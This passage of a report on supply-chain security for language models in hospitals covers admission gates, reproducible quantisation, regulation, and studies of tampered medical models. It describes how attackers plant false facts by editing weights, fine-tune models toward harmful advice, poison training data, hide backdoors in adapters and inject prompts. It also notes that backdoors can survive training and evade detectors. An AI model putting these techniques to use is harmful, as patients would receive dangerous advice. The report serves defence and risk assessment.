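1. It checks the file format and refuses unsafe ways of loading the model, such as pickle.
2. It verifies signatures and provenance, if there are any.
3. It scans packages and model files for malicious code without running them.
4. For high-risk artefacts, it can also use signals from a test run, such as an attempt to contact an outside server.

The admission gate can allow the artefact, block it, or quarantine it until a person reviews it. It records the reasons for each decision. Artefacts that pass still run with few permissions and restricted network access, in case the gate has missed something.

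Tan and colleagues describe a case in which a team downloads an unsigned model and tokenizer from a public hub, in a format that allows code to run on loading. The gate quarantines the release and requests a safer format or a signature. If the model starts unexpected programs when loaded in an isolated test environment, the gate blocks it.

A model version spoofing attack with altered weights in a safe format would be harder to judge. An unsigned fake would go into quarantine for lack of evidence, but so would any legitimate unsigned release. The scan would find nothing in either, and the reviewer would have little other evidence to tell them apart. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks can't fully detect backdoors and that some risks need task-specific tests. A hospital would need to test the model on medical questions with known answers.

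The four-page paper contains no measurements of accuracy or overhead. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious models from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. They would time the hashing, scanning and signature checks, count false alarms on clean models, and count the quarantine records that staff could use to work out what to fix. They define coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything would have 100% coverage, so the number of false alarms will matter at least as much.

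### Why the original signature doesn't cover a copy

Many models submitted for admission will be modified copies. Quantising a model changes its files, so the original signature no longer applies. Merging two models, for example by averaging their weights as αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, produces a model that neither original signature covers. An adapter leaves the base files unchanged, so their signature stays valid, but it does not cover the adapter or the behaviour of the two together.

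Whoever converts a model can sign the converted copy, but a dishonest converter can also produce a valid signature for altered weights. To verify the conversion, someone has to repeat it from the original weights and compare the results.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether an outsider could check a quantised model by repeating its conversion from the full-precision weights. They write the conversion as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E), where Q is the quantised model and W the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets the precision of each part of the model. C is calibration data that indicates which weights matter most, M covers the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata, and E is the computing environment, including the compiler and processor. If any of these is unknown, a repeated conversion may give different bytes, and the outsider can't tell whether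 tampering caused the difference.

In August 2026, researchers took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for the GGUF file format and excluded two that contained no GGUF weights. They checked one representative file from each of the other 198 and found that no publisher had disclosed everything needed to repeat the conversion. In 148 cases, only the record of the environment and software version was missing. The descriptions of 19 models gave the release of llama.cpp, the conversion program, but none gave the compiler or the processor type used for the conversion.

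GGUF has no field for the environment, so the figure of zero is less damning than it looks. Liu and Tsai therefore tried to re-create eight files from four repositories by a publisher who discloses more than most. They matched one file using only the published information. After adding the exact recipe and a compiler setting, they matched seven on an ordinary x86 processor and five on an ARM processor. The eighth file came from an older release of llama.cpp, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

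The compiler setting controls how the processor calculates a × b + c. The processor can round once at the end, or also round after the multiplication, and the results sometimes differ in the last digit. During quantisation, this difference can change the scale chosen for a whole block of weights. With default settings, the two types of processor produced different files in three of four quantisation formats. With the combined calculation switched off, the files matched in all four. Switching it off had no measurable effect on quality in the one model tested, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 10.750 instead of 10.744.

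The calibration data was a bigger obstacle. Liu and Tsai recomputed it for one model from the same text, and none of the 186 entries matched the original. Quantising with the recomputed data changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers. A converter therefore has to publish the calibration file itself, not just name the text.

An attacker can hide changes to a model among these legitimate differences. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small changes spread evenly over the weights would look like ordinary variation between computers. A targeted attack needed far fewer. Liu and Tsai changed the numbers that represent a single word, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Their statistical tests did not detect the change. The same method worked on a second prompt but failed on a third.

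### Repeating the conversion

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest of all the inputs, (H(W), θ, C, E, M). Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish whether their digests matched, in a public log from which nobody could remove a bad result. A hospital would only need to check the log. Liu and Tsai also want llama.cpp to make the reproducible compiler setting the default. A proposal to do so was still open in September 2026.

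Checking a random sample of the model would be cheaper, but it works badly against small changes. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks and a rebuilder checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are altered, the rebuilder has to check about 810,000 for a 95% chance of catching the attack. If only one is altered, the rebuilder has to check 95% of the model and might as well repeat the whole conversion.

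No existing standard that Liu and Tsai examined requires enough information for this. CycloneDX lists a model's components. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, includes digests of the original weights, the quantised model and the conversion tool. Neither requires the calibration data or a description of the environment detailed enough to re-create it.

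Repeating the conversion also can't detect a fault in the original weights. In the *Mind the Gap* attack, the weights become malicious only after quantisation, even when nobody tampers with the process, so everyone who repeats the conversion would get the same malicious file and report a match. The trial covered one conversion program and mostly one family of models, so other quantisation methods may be harder to reproduce.

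A hospital can avoid much of the problem by quantising a signed model in-house. It then knows every input and can keep its own record. If it repeats the conversion with the same settings on a second machine, a different digest would suggest a fault or an intruder on one of the machines.

### Many attestations in one file

Training, fine-tuning, testing and quantising a model could produce dozens of attestations, such as a test score or a record that model B is a quantised copy of model A. The current model signing format allows one claim per file, which Maruseac thinks won't scale. His group at OpenSSF is working on a second version that would hold all of a model's attestations in a single file and still support existing signatures. The group also wants to sign datasets and the instruction files that AI agents use.

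In July 2026 the group had not settled on a format. Its first proposal put each signed statement on its own line, but anyone could then delete a line without invalidating the others. Some programs might also be unable to process every type of statement.

How much a missing line matters depends on the hospital's rules. If the gate requires a record of the quantisation, deleting that line only gets the model rejected. If the gate accepts any model without a recorded test failure, an attacker can get a failed model through by deleting the record of the failure. Under SLSA's principle for optional fields, removing a field should never turn a refusal into an approval. A gate that followed this principle would require positive evidence, such as a signed pass on a particular test, and reject any model that lacked it.

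Checking dozens of statements is a lot of work for a hospital's IT department. SLSA defines a summary attestation, in which a trusted verifier checks the individual records and signs a single verdict. Several hospitals could share one verifier, though a mistake or break-in at that verifier would affect all of them.

### What US regulators ask of updates

The manufacturer of a medical device that includes an LLM has legal duties that a model publisher doesn't have. In the US, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a significant change to a device. For devices that use AI, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, offers an alternative in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It can approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then release each update that the plan covers without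 a new marketing application, as *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains.

According to Jha's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) must describe the changes, give a protocol for making them and assess their impact. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its model on newer records and commit to releasing only versions that reach a set accuracy. Any change outside the plan still needs FDA review.

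A plan of this kind controls what the manufacturer may release, but a hospital can't use it to tell whether an update is genuine. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, reissued in February 2026, covers that problem. Under it, manufacturers should describe the whole path of an update from their server to the device, and protect it even where it crosses equipment they don't control. In the FDA's example, the path runs from an update server to the clinic machine that programs heart implants. Nagaraja and Bahsi's hospital assistant has a similar update path.

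The guidance also recommends that manufacturers tell users how to download authorised software with an identifiable version, and supply a machine-readable list of its components. An appendix to the 2023 edition recommended that devices refuse any update that fails a cryptographic check, and that manufacturers sign version numbers to prevent rollback attacks. These are recommendations, although US law does require makers of connected devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws.

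The guidance also covers attacks that could harm many patients at once. A fake model update is one example, since every patient whose clinician uses the assistant would get answers from the same altered weights.

### What EU rules ask

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also state the minimum IT security measures that users need, such as protection against unauthorised access. Most software devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses them, and the manufacturer must get that body's approval for substantial changes.

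The AI Act of 2024 classes AI in devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk and adds duties for its providers. They must take measures against attacks on their training data and on the pre-trained components they use. As with the American change plan, a system that continues to learn after release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider set out in the first one. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

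Neither EU law specifically requires a signed model manifest or a SLSA record. A manufacturer could use them as evidence that it protects its updates, and a hospital could demand them in a purchasing contract without waiting for a regulator to require them.

### Hospital uses outside the device rules

Whether these rules apply depends mainly on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. A general-purpose model on a public hub is not a medical device, because its publisher doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment. Software for scheduling, billing and routine letters generally falls outside the device rules in the US and the EU.

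US law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely on it. The exemption doesn't cover advice for patients, so an assistant like Nagaraja and Bahsi's, which answers both clinicians and patients, could be exempt when clinicians use it but count as a medical device when patients do. It is hard to judge whether clinicians can review the basis for a language model's recommendation, because the model can give a plausible reason that had no part in producing its answer.

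In the EU, a hospital that makes a device for its own use is exempt from many of the manufacturer's duties. It still has to meet the general safety requirements and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its needs. The AI Act can also apply to systems that are not medical devices, such as those that prioritise emergency patients.

A tool outside these rules can still affect care. An AI assistant that summarises records for staff might omit an allergy after a fake update, and a doctor might prescribe from the summary. FDA guidance covers part of this problem, including functions that are not devices but could affect one if someone hacked them, but it is addressed to device manufacturers. A hospital that downloads an open model for office work has no device manufacturer to rely on, so it has to set up its own check for admitting new versions and decide which provenance records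 to require.

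## What a tampered model does to medical answers

A fake update with altered weights in a safe file format contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect, so a hospital may have to judge the model by its answers. Several research groups have altered models to see how much the answers change and whether standard tests detect the tampering.

In the main medical studies, the researchers tampered with models they already controlled. They did not try to get the altered models past a signature check or through a hospital's update process. Their experiments show what a fake could do once a hospital had accepted it, but provide little evidence of how likely a hospital is to accept one. A real deployment would also add its own instructions, patient records and perhaps quantisation, any of which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

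### Changing a single fact

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) altered four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron, a medical model built from Llama-2. They wanted each model to state a chosen falsehood, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar (insulin makes it worse).

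The method depends on how a language model stores facts. A model is a stack of layers, and part of each layer works somewhat like a lookup table. When the model processes the word "insulin", this part computes a list of numbers k, the key. A matrix of weights W then turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which makes related words such as "high blood sugar" more likely to follow. To plant a falsehood, the attacker works out a value v′ that favours the false words, then replaces W with a matrix W′ chosen so that W′k = v′ and the keys of other facts still produce almost the same values. The matrix in one layer holds about 1.1% of the model's weights, and the rest stay unchanged. Mithril Security made PoisonGPT with an edit of this kind, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), an early case study on breast cancer.

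Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false biomedical facts. GPT-4o wrote the test prompts, and a doctor with 12 years of experience checked 50 entries and found 47 sound. After the edits, the models favoured the false statements even when the researchers reworded the prompts. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023), gives figures for GPT-J on a similar set of 1,038 facts. Before the edit, the model assigned a higher probability to the false completion than to the true one for 2.4% of the facts. After the edit, this rose to 99.7%, or 95.0% with reworded prompts. The model's perplexity was 7.82 both before and after, so its general performance had not declined.

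The falsehoods also appeared in longer answers. One altered model wrote that ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, had proved effective against low blood pressure, and it offered possible mechanisms. Other answers would have made a reader suspicious. After the model was edited to say that mosquito bites cause Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which ticks transmit, it answered a question about the disease's symptoms by describing winter weather in Colorado. GPT-J dates from 2021, and a newer model would probably have written more convincing answers.

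For a harder test, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements, each aimed at a question from the US medical licensing exam. The altered Llama-3 answered 36.0% of these questions differently from the original, including any changes from one wrong answer to another. The edits were therefore much less effective on exam questions than on sentences close to the planted ones.

Researchers who edit models for benign reasons have also had difficulty changing medical knowledge reliably. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested such edits with questions from two medical entrance exams. The edits typically worked less than half the time, carried over poorly to new situations and often damaged other facts. An edit can also be superficial. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) showed that an edited model can revert to its original answer when certain text comes before the question,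 such as that answer repeated several times. A clinician using a tampered model might therefore get the false answer in one conversation and the true one in the next.

### From a false fact to a wrong decision

A model can repeat a falsehood when asked about it directly and still mostly act on the truth. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) showed this with eight models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B. Tian and Rizoiu trained the models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained comparison models on the true versions.

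With 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. The same models then answered seven yes-or-no questions in a guessing game, and a simple program used only those answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the truthfully trained models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 2.7%. The program can correct one wrong answer in seven, which partly explains the small effect.

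It doesn't explain all of it, at least in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. This model chose the false capital in every direct test, but on single questions that distinguished the true capital from the false one, it favoured the false capital only 42.4% of the time. The rate for truthfully trained models was 27% to 29%.

A model can also prefer a true fact but still use the false one in a decision. After training on 500 false statements per country, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 12 of the 18 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one. Capitals are very different from drug doses, but a hospital could face the same problem. A new model might give the right maximum dose for a drug when asked, yet use a wrong one when it drafts a medication plan.

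### Training a model to give harmful advice

An attacker can also change a model's advice on a whole task. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,200 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of US critical care patients. They kept 200 notes for testing and fine-tuned on the rest.

The models' three tasks were to decide whether a patient should get a COVID-19 vaccine, suggest drugs, and recommend diagnostic tests. For each note, the researchers produced a normal answer and a harmful one. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine with a plausible medical reason, prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or ordered a long list of unnecessary scans. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of each model on the normal answers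 and another on the harmful ones.

| Model | Recommends the vaccine (normal → harmful training) | Prescribes the dangerous combination | Recommends an ultrasound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100.0% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100.0% |
| PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

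The Llama results matter most for model version spoofing, because hospitals can download and run those models themselves. The effect grew with the share of harmful answers in the training data. This limits an attacker who can add only a few examples to someone else's data, but not one who prepares a fake update and so controls all the training data.

Instructions alone had a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues added harmful instructions to the prompt and left the weights unchanged, GPT-4's vaccine recommendations fell from 100% to 4.0%, and its prescriptions of the dangerous combination rose from 0.5% to 80.6%. An attacker could put similar instructions in a forged chat template.

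Tampering would be hard to recognise from one model's recommendations alone, because untampered models also disagreed widely. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient and Llama-2 70B for only 8.0%. A hospital would need the previous version's answers to the same cases to notice a sudden change.

### Signs of tampering in the weights

Yang and colleagues also looked for traces of the harmful training data in the weights of Llama-3.3 70B. They had fine-tuned it with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. The model uses W + BA in place of W. The largest numbers in A, and especially in B, tended to be bigger when the training data contained more harmful answers.

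Checking for unusually large weights is a weak test on its own because, as Yang and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether a model's weights are unusually large without a clean model to compare them with. An attacker could also add the fine-tuning update BA to the original weights W before releasing the files, so the hospital would see only the sum. Shrinking the largest weights reduced the attack's success rate on X-rays from 100% to 72%, but helped less on the tasks where the attack was strongest.

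Rewording the input lowered the average success of the fine-tuning attack by about 43% on GPT-4o and 17% on Llama-3.3. When the researchers repeated the attack with reworded prompts in the training data, rewording the input lowered its success by only about 10% on GPT-4o and made no real difference on Llama-3.3. An attacker who expected this defence could therefore prepare for it.

### False articles in the training data

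In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues took a less direct route by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset (summarised by the US government's AHRQ PSNet in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 fake articles. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, reports that common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) could not detect the poisoned models.

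The effect looks much smaller than in the fine-tuning study, though the two studies measured different things. But this attacker doesn't need access to the model and only has to put articles where the publisher will collect them. The publisher would then sign the resulting model in good faith, and it would pass every check of its origin. An attacker who can already deliver a fake update has little reason to use this slower method.

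The amount of poisoned data needed for an attack may not grow much with the size of the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough across several model sizes, while 100 were too few. Some defences, such as *SCOUT* (2025), which was tested on medical data, filter out suspicious examples before training, but a hospital that receives a finished model can't do this.

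Alber and colleagues' defence checks a model's answers by comparing their medical claims with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations such as which drug treats which disease. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this rate with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one alarm in five was false.

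This kind of check would work just as well on a fake update, because it doesn't depend on how the falsehood got into the model. It should catch the false claim that insulin treats low blood sugar, but it would probably miss a recommendation for an unnecessary ultrasound, because that advice can be bad without containing a false statement.

### Backdoors and malicious adapters

The altered models described so far can give bad answers to anyone who asks about the affected subject. A model with a backdoor does so only when the input contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes BadCLM, an attack that succeeded 90% of the time on four clinical language models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. These models produce a prediction rather than written advice, so the result may not carry over directly to a medical assistant.

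The backdoor can be in a small trained prompt instead of the main weights. *BAPLe++* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes such a prompt for use with a medical model. The model's own files stay unchanged, so their digests would still match those from the model's publisher. The usual validation wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because it uses only clean data.

Adapters carry a similar risk. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that an attacker can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter by poisoning its training data, and noted that users often deploy adapters after only a quick check. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026), a review of healthcare models, warns that one malicious adapter can end up in many applications because users combine adapters.

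Researchers have tried to detect such adapters from their weights, without running them. The method in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) mostly assumes that the attacker hasn't adapted to the detector. That assumption is risky, since the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the detector PEFTGuard caught none of the adapters made with a newer attack.

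### Whether tampering survives further training

Nagaraja and Bahsi's hospital uses its model as delivered, but other hospitals fine-tune theirs, which could remove a planted falsehood by accident. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this with general facts across 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. On one set of facts, full fine-tuning reduced the success of the edits by an average of 38%, and LoRA by 29%. The effect of full fine-tuning varied widely by model, with a reduction of 74% in Llama-2 but less than 5% in GPT-J. A hospital therefore couldn't count on fine-tuning to remove a false fact.

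Backdoors also vary in how well they survive further training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that some backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), simple backdoors almost disappeared after fine-tuning on clean data, while backdoors designed to last remained almost fully effective.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a more deliberate defence on Qwen3-8B. The models could use tools, and a trigger such as a place name made them delete a file or transfer money. The defender, who doesn't know the trigger, trains a second, known backdoor into the model and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping this also removes the original backdoor.

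The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases the backdoor survived wholly or partly, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. After the second step, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. In models with several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

These results are encouraging for an 8-billion-parameter model, but measuring them required knowing the original triggers. A hospital wouldn't know the trigger, so it couldn't confirm that the treatment of its model had worked.

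### Which changes benchmarks reveal

| Change | When the model answers wrongly | What an ordinary benchmark is likely to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False fact or biased advice | When a question touches the affected subject | Little or nothing, unless the benchmark covers that subject |
| Backdoor | When the input contains the trigger | Nothing, unless a question happens to contain the trigger |
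| General loss of quality | On many kinds of question | A lower score, but not its cause |

A false fact is hard to detect from a benchmark score because it changes few answers. If tampering changes the answers to m of a benchmark's N questions, the score can change by at most m/N. A false fact that affects three questions out of 1,000 lowers the score by at most 0.3 percentage points. That is less than the statistical uncertainty (standard error) of about 1.1 points for each score in Yang and colleagues' tests on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

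Attacks on a whole task can also leave benchmark scores almost unchanged. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data for particular tasks and found that performance on three general benchmarks stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues concluded that their poisoned GPT-4o models scored similarly to the clean ones. The model trained to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three medical benchmarks.

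Two other results are less reassuring for an attacker. The model trained to prescribe the dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, while its clean counterpart scored 67.7%. The model trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, another exam-based test, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart. Both differences are more than three times their standard error. But one of the clean models scored only 61.6% on PubMedQA, so a hospital couldn't have treated a score of 61.2% as evidence of tampering. The drop on MedMCQA is better evidence, because all the clean models scored above 72%.

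Even a large drop in a benchmark score may have an innocent cause. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about the spleen and tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions on many subjects. It scored 8.0 points lower than the original model, but a model trained the same way on true statements lost only 0.2 points less. Most of the loss came from the extra training, which made the model worse at other things, and very little came from the false statements.

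The damage was also uneven, which the overall score didn't show. Accuracy on anatomy questions fell by 15.6 points. In a follow-up, the researchers trained one model on the false statements mixed with general instruction data, and another on the instruction data alone. The overall gap between them was 1.6 points, small enough for a hospital to accept in a routine update.

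## From a wrong answer to patient harm, and how the risk is scored

A false answer from a tampered model harms a patient only if someone acts on it. The criminals who uploaded fake models to Hugging Face in 2026 mostly wanted passwords and computing power, so their attacks don't show how a fake update that changed medical advice would affect patients. Estimates of that harm have to come from experiments on how doctors respond to wrong advice, and from security researchers' judgements about how easily an attacker could deliver such an update.

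### How often doctors follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group saw error-free suggestions, while the other saw suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the model. Despite their training, the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

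Other studies use a model's ordinary mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answers. Llama-4 Scout is an open-weight model, so a hospital could run it on its own servers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which is a good reason for hospitals to want such a tool.

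In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these cases, or 35%. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer, compared with two of the 25 where they judged that none did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting citations at random, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the result suggests that a tampered model could mislead physicians more easily if it cited a genuine document that seemed to support its false answer.

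Trust from earlier use could also help an attacker. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A fake update would have a similar advantage, because staff would already be used to good answers from the genuine version. However, the experiment did not use a language model, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a model with one planted falsehood would be.

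A doctor who agrees with a model's wrong answer might have been wrong without it too. In a randomised crossover trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' readings with and without an AI model's predictions. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, their diagnosis without AI was also wrong, and in the other 12 it was right. The model's errors were probably concentrated in cases that the pathologists also found difficult.

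An attacker can choose which subject the model gets wrong, so these rates may not apply to a fake update. Most doctors would reject the claim that insulin treats low blood sugar, but fewer would notice a wrong maximum dose for a drug they seldom prescribe. Wrong answers may also affect less experienced staff more. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased answers removed much of the benefit.

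*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies use written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations. On a ward, a pharmacist might catch the error, but a tired doctor might check less carefully than a study volunteer. The assistant in Nagaraja and Bahsi's threat model also answers patients directly, and they would presumably be easier to mislead because they usually know less medicine than the participants in these studies.

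### How one update can repeat an error

A forged model that gives wrong information about a drug can affect the patients of everyone who uses it, not just those of one mistaken doctor. Other hospitals that install the same forged model would get the same errors.

Suppose staff ask a model n questions a day. A fraction q of them touch on a planted falsehood, and the model gives the false answer to a fraction w of those. Staff who would otherwise have decided correctly follow it in a fraction f of cases. After t days, the expected number of wrong decisions is

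D = n × q × w × f × t.

In an invented example, hospital staff ask a model 2,000 questions a day. One in 500 concerns the affected drug, and the model answers 90% of these falsely. If staff follow the false answers 35% of the time, as in Chanda and colleagues' study, they make about 1.3 wrong decisions a day, or 38 a month. Nurses and pharmacists would stop some of these before they reached the patient, and many of the others would do no lasting damage. A backdoor with a rare trigger would apply to a much smaller share of questions (q) and might affect nobody for months.

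A second opinion also protects patients less when both doctors use the same model. Two doctors who work separately seldom make the same mistake, but if both ask the tampered assistant, they may get the same wrong dose and take the agreement as confirmation.

### The first risk assessment

In 2026, Nagaraja and Bahsi published two attempts to score threats to their hospital assistant. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* starts from an attacker's goal, such as intervening in medical procedures, and uses it as the root of an attack tree. The branches are ways to reach that goal. At an OR node, the attacker needs only one of the steps below it, while at an AND node the attacker needs all of them.

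The tree for medical procedures has five main branches: prompt injection, poor handling of LLM sessions, errors in the orchestrator, model tampering, and interception of the user's web session. Model version spoofing belongs under model tampering, but that branch also covers poisoning the training data and stealing the model, so the branch's score is not specific to fake updates.

Nagaraja and Bahsi rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. For likelihood, they consider how much technical skill and knowledge of medicine and clinical procedures the attack requires. Prompt injection requires little of either, so they give it a 4. They give model tampering a 2 if the attacker has to break into the infrastructure, and a 3 if the attacker is an insider, such as an engineer who can already fine-tune the model.

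The table lists the three risks they think tampering could contribute to. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows their impact score multiplied by their likelihood of 2 to 3 for tampering.

| Risk | Published score (likelihood × impact) | Score if tampering were the only route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 × 5 = 20 | 10 to 15 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 × 4 = 16 | 8 to 12 |
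| Unauthorised procedures | 3 × 4 = 12 | 8 to 12 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each risk on its most plausible route alone, so their published score of 20 for misdiagnosis is based on prompt injection. They note that if a hospital protected its prompts better, a less likely route such as model poisoning could become the main one and the score would change.

An experiment supports their view that prompt injection is easy once an attacker can alter a prompt. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) added hidden instructions to simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 trials, compared with 4 of 108 without the instructions. In a smaller test of the same attack, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended thalidomide,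 which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attempts. The researchers inserted the instructions themselves, so these rates do not account for how hard it would be to get them into a real patient's conversation.

The likelihood score of 2 to 3 for tampering is based on the assumption that the attacker needs access to the weights or the training system. An attacker who registers an abandoned publisher name on Hugging Face needs neither. If a hospital's update process requests that publisher's model by name and installs whatever arrives, a 2 looks too low. A 4 seems closer, which on Nagaraja and Bahsi's scale means that known techniques exist and moderate defences are in place. For a hospital that pins its versions and checks signatures, a 2 is reasonable.

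The highest score on the impact scale, 5, covers both life-threatening harm and failures of the whole system, and misdiagnosis gets a 5 however many patients it affects. A prompt injection that endangers one patient therefore gets the same impact score as a fake update that endangers hundreds. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they planned to have clinicians and security specialists review later.

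### The second assessment and its formula

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi replace the likelihood ratings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. For each step in an attack tree, they look for a real flaw of a similar kind in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and borrow its ratings. They then calculate the step's exploitability, or how easily an attacker could carry it out:

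E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The four factors have fixed values in version 3.1 of CVSS. A higher value means an easier attack.

| Factor | What it describes | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AV, attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Any network 0.85, neighbouring network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical access 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
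| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether a legitimate user has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

Model tampering gets 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest result the formula can give. An attack gets this score when it works over the internet and needs no special conditions, no account and no help from a user.

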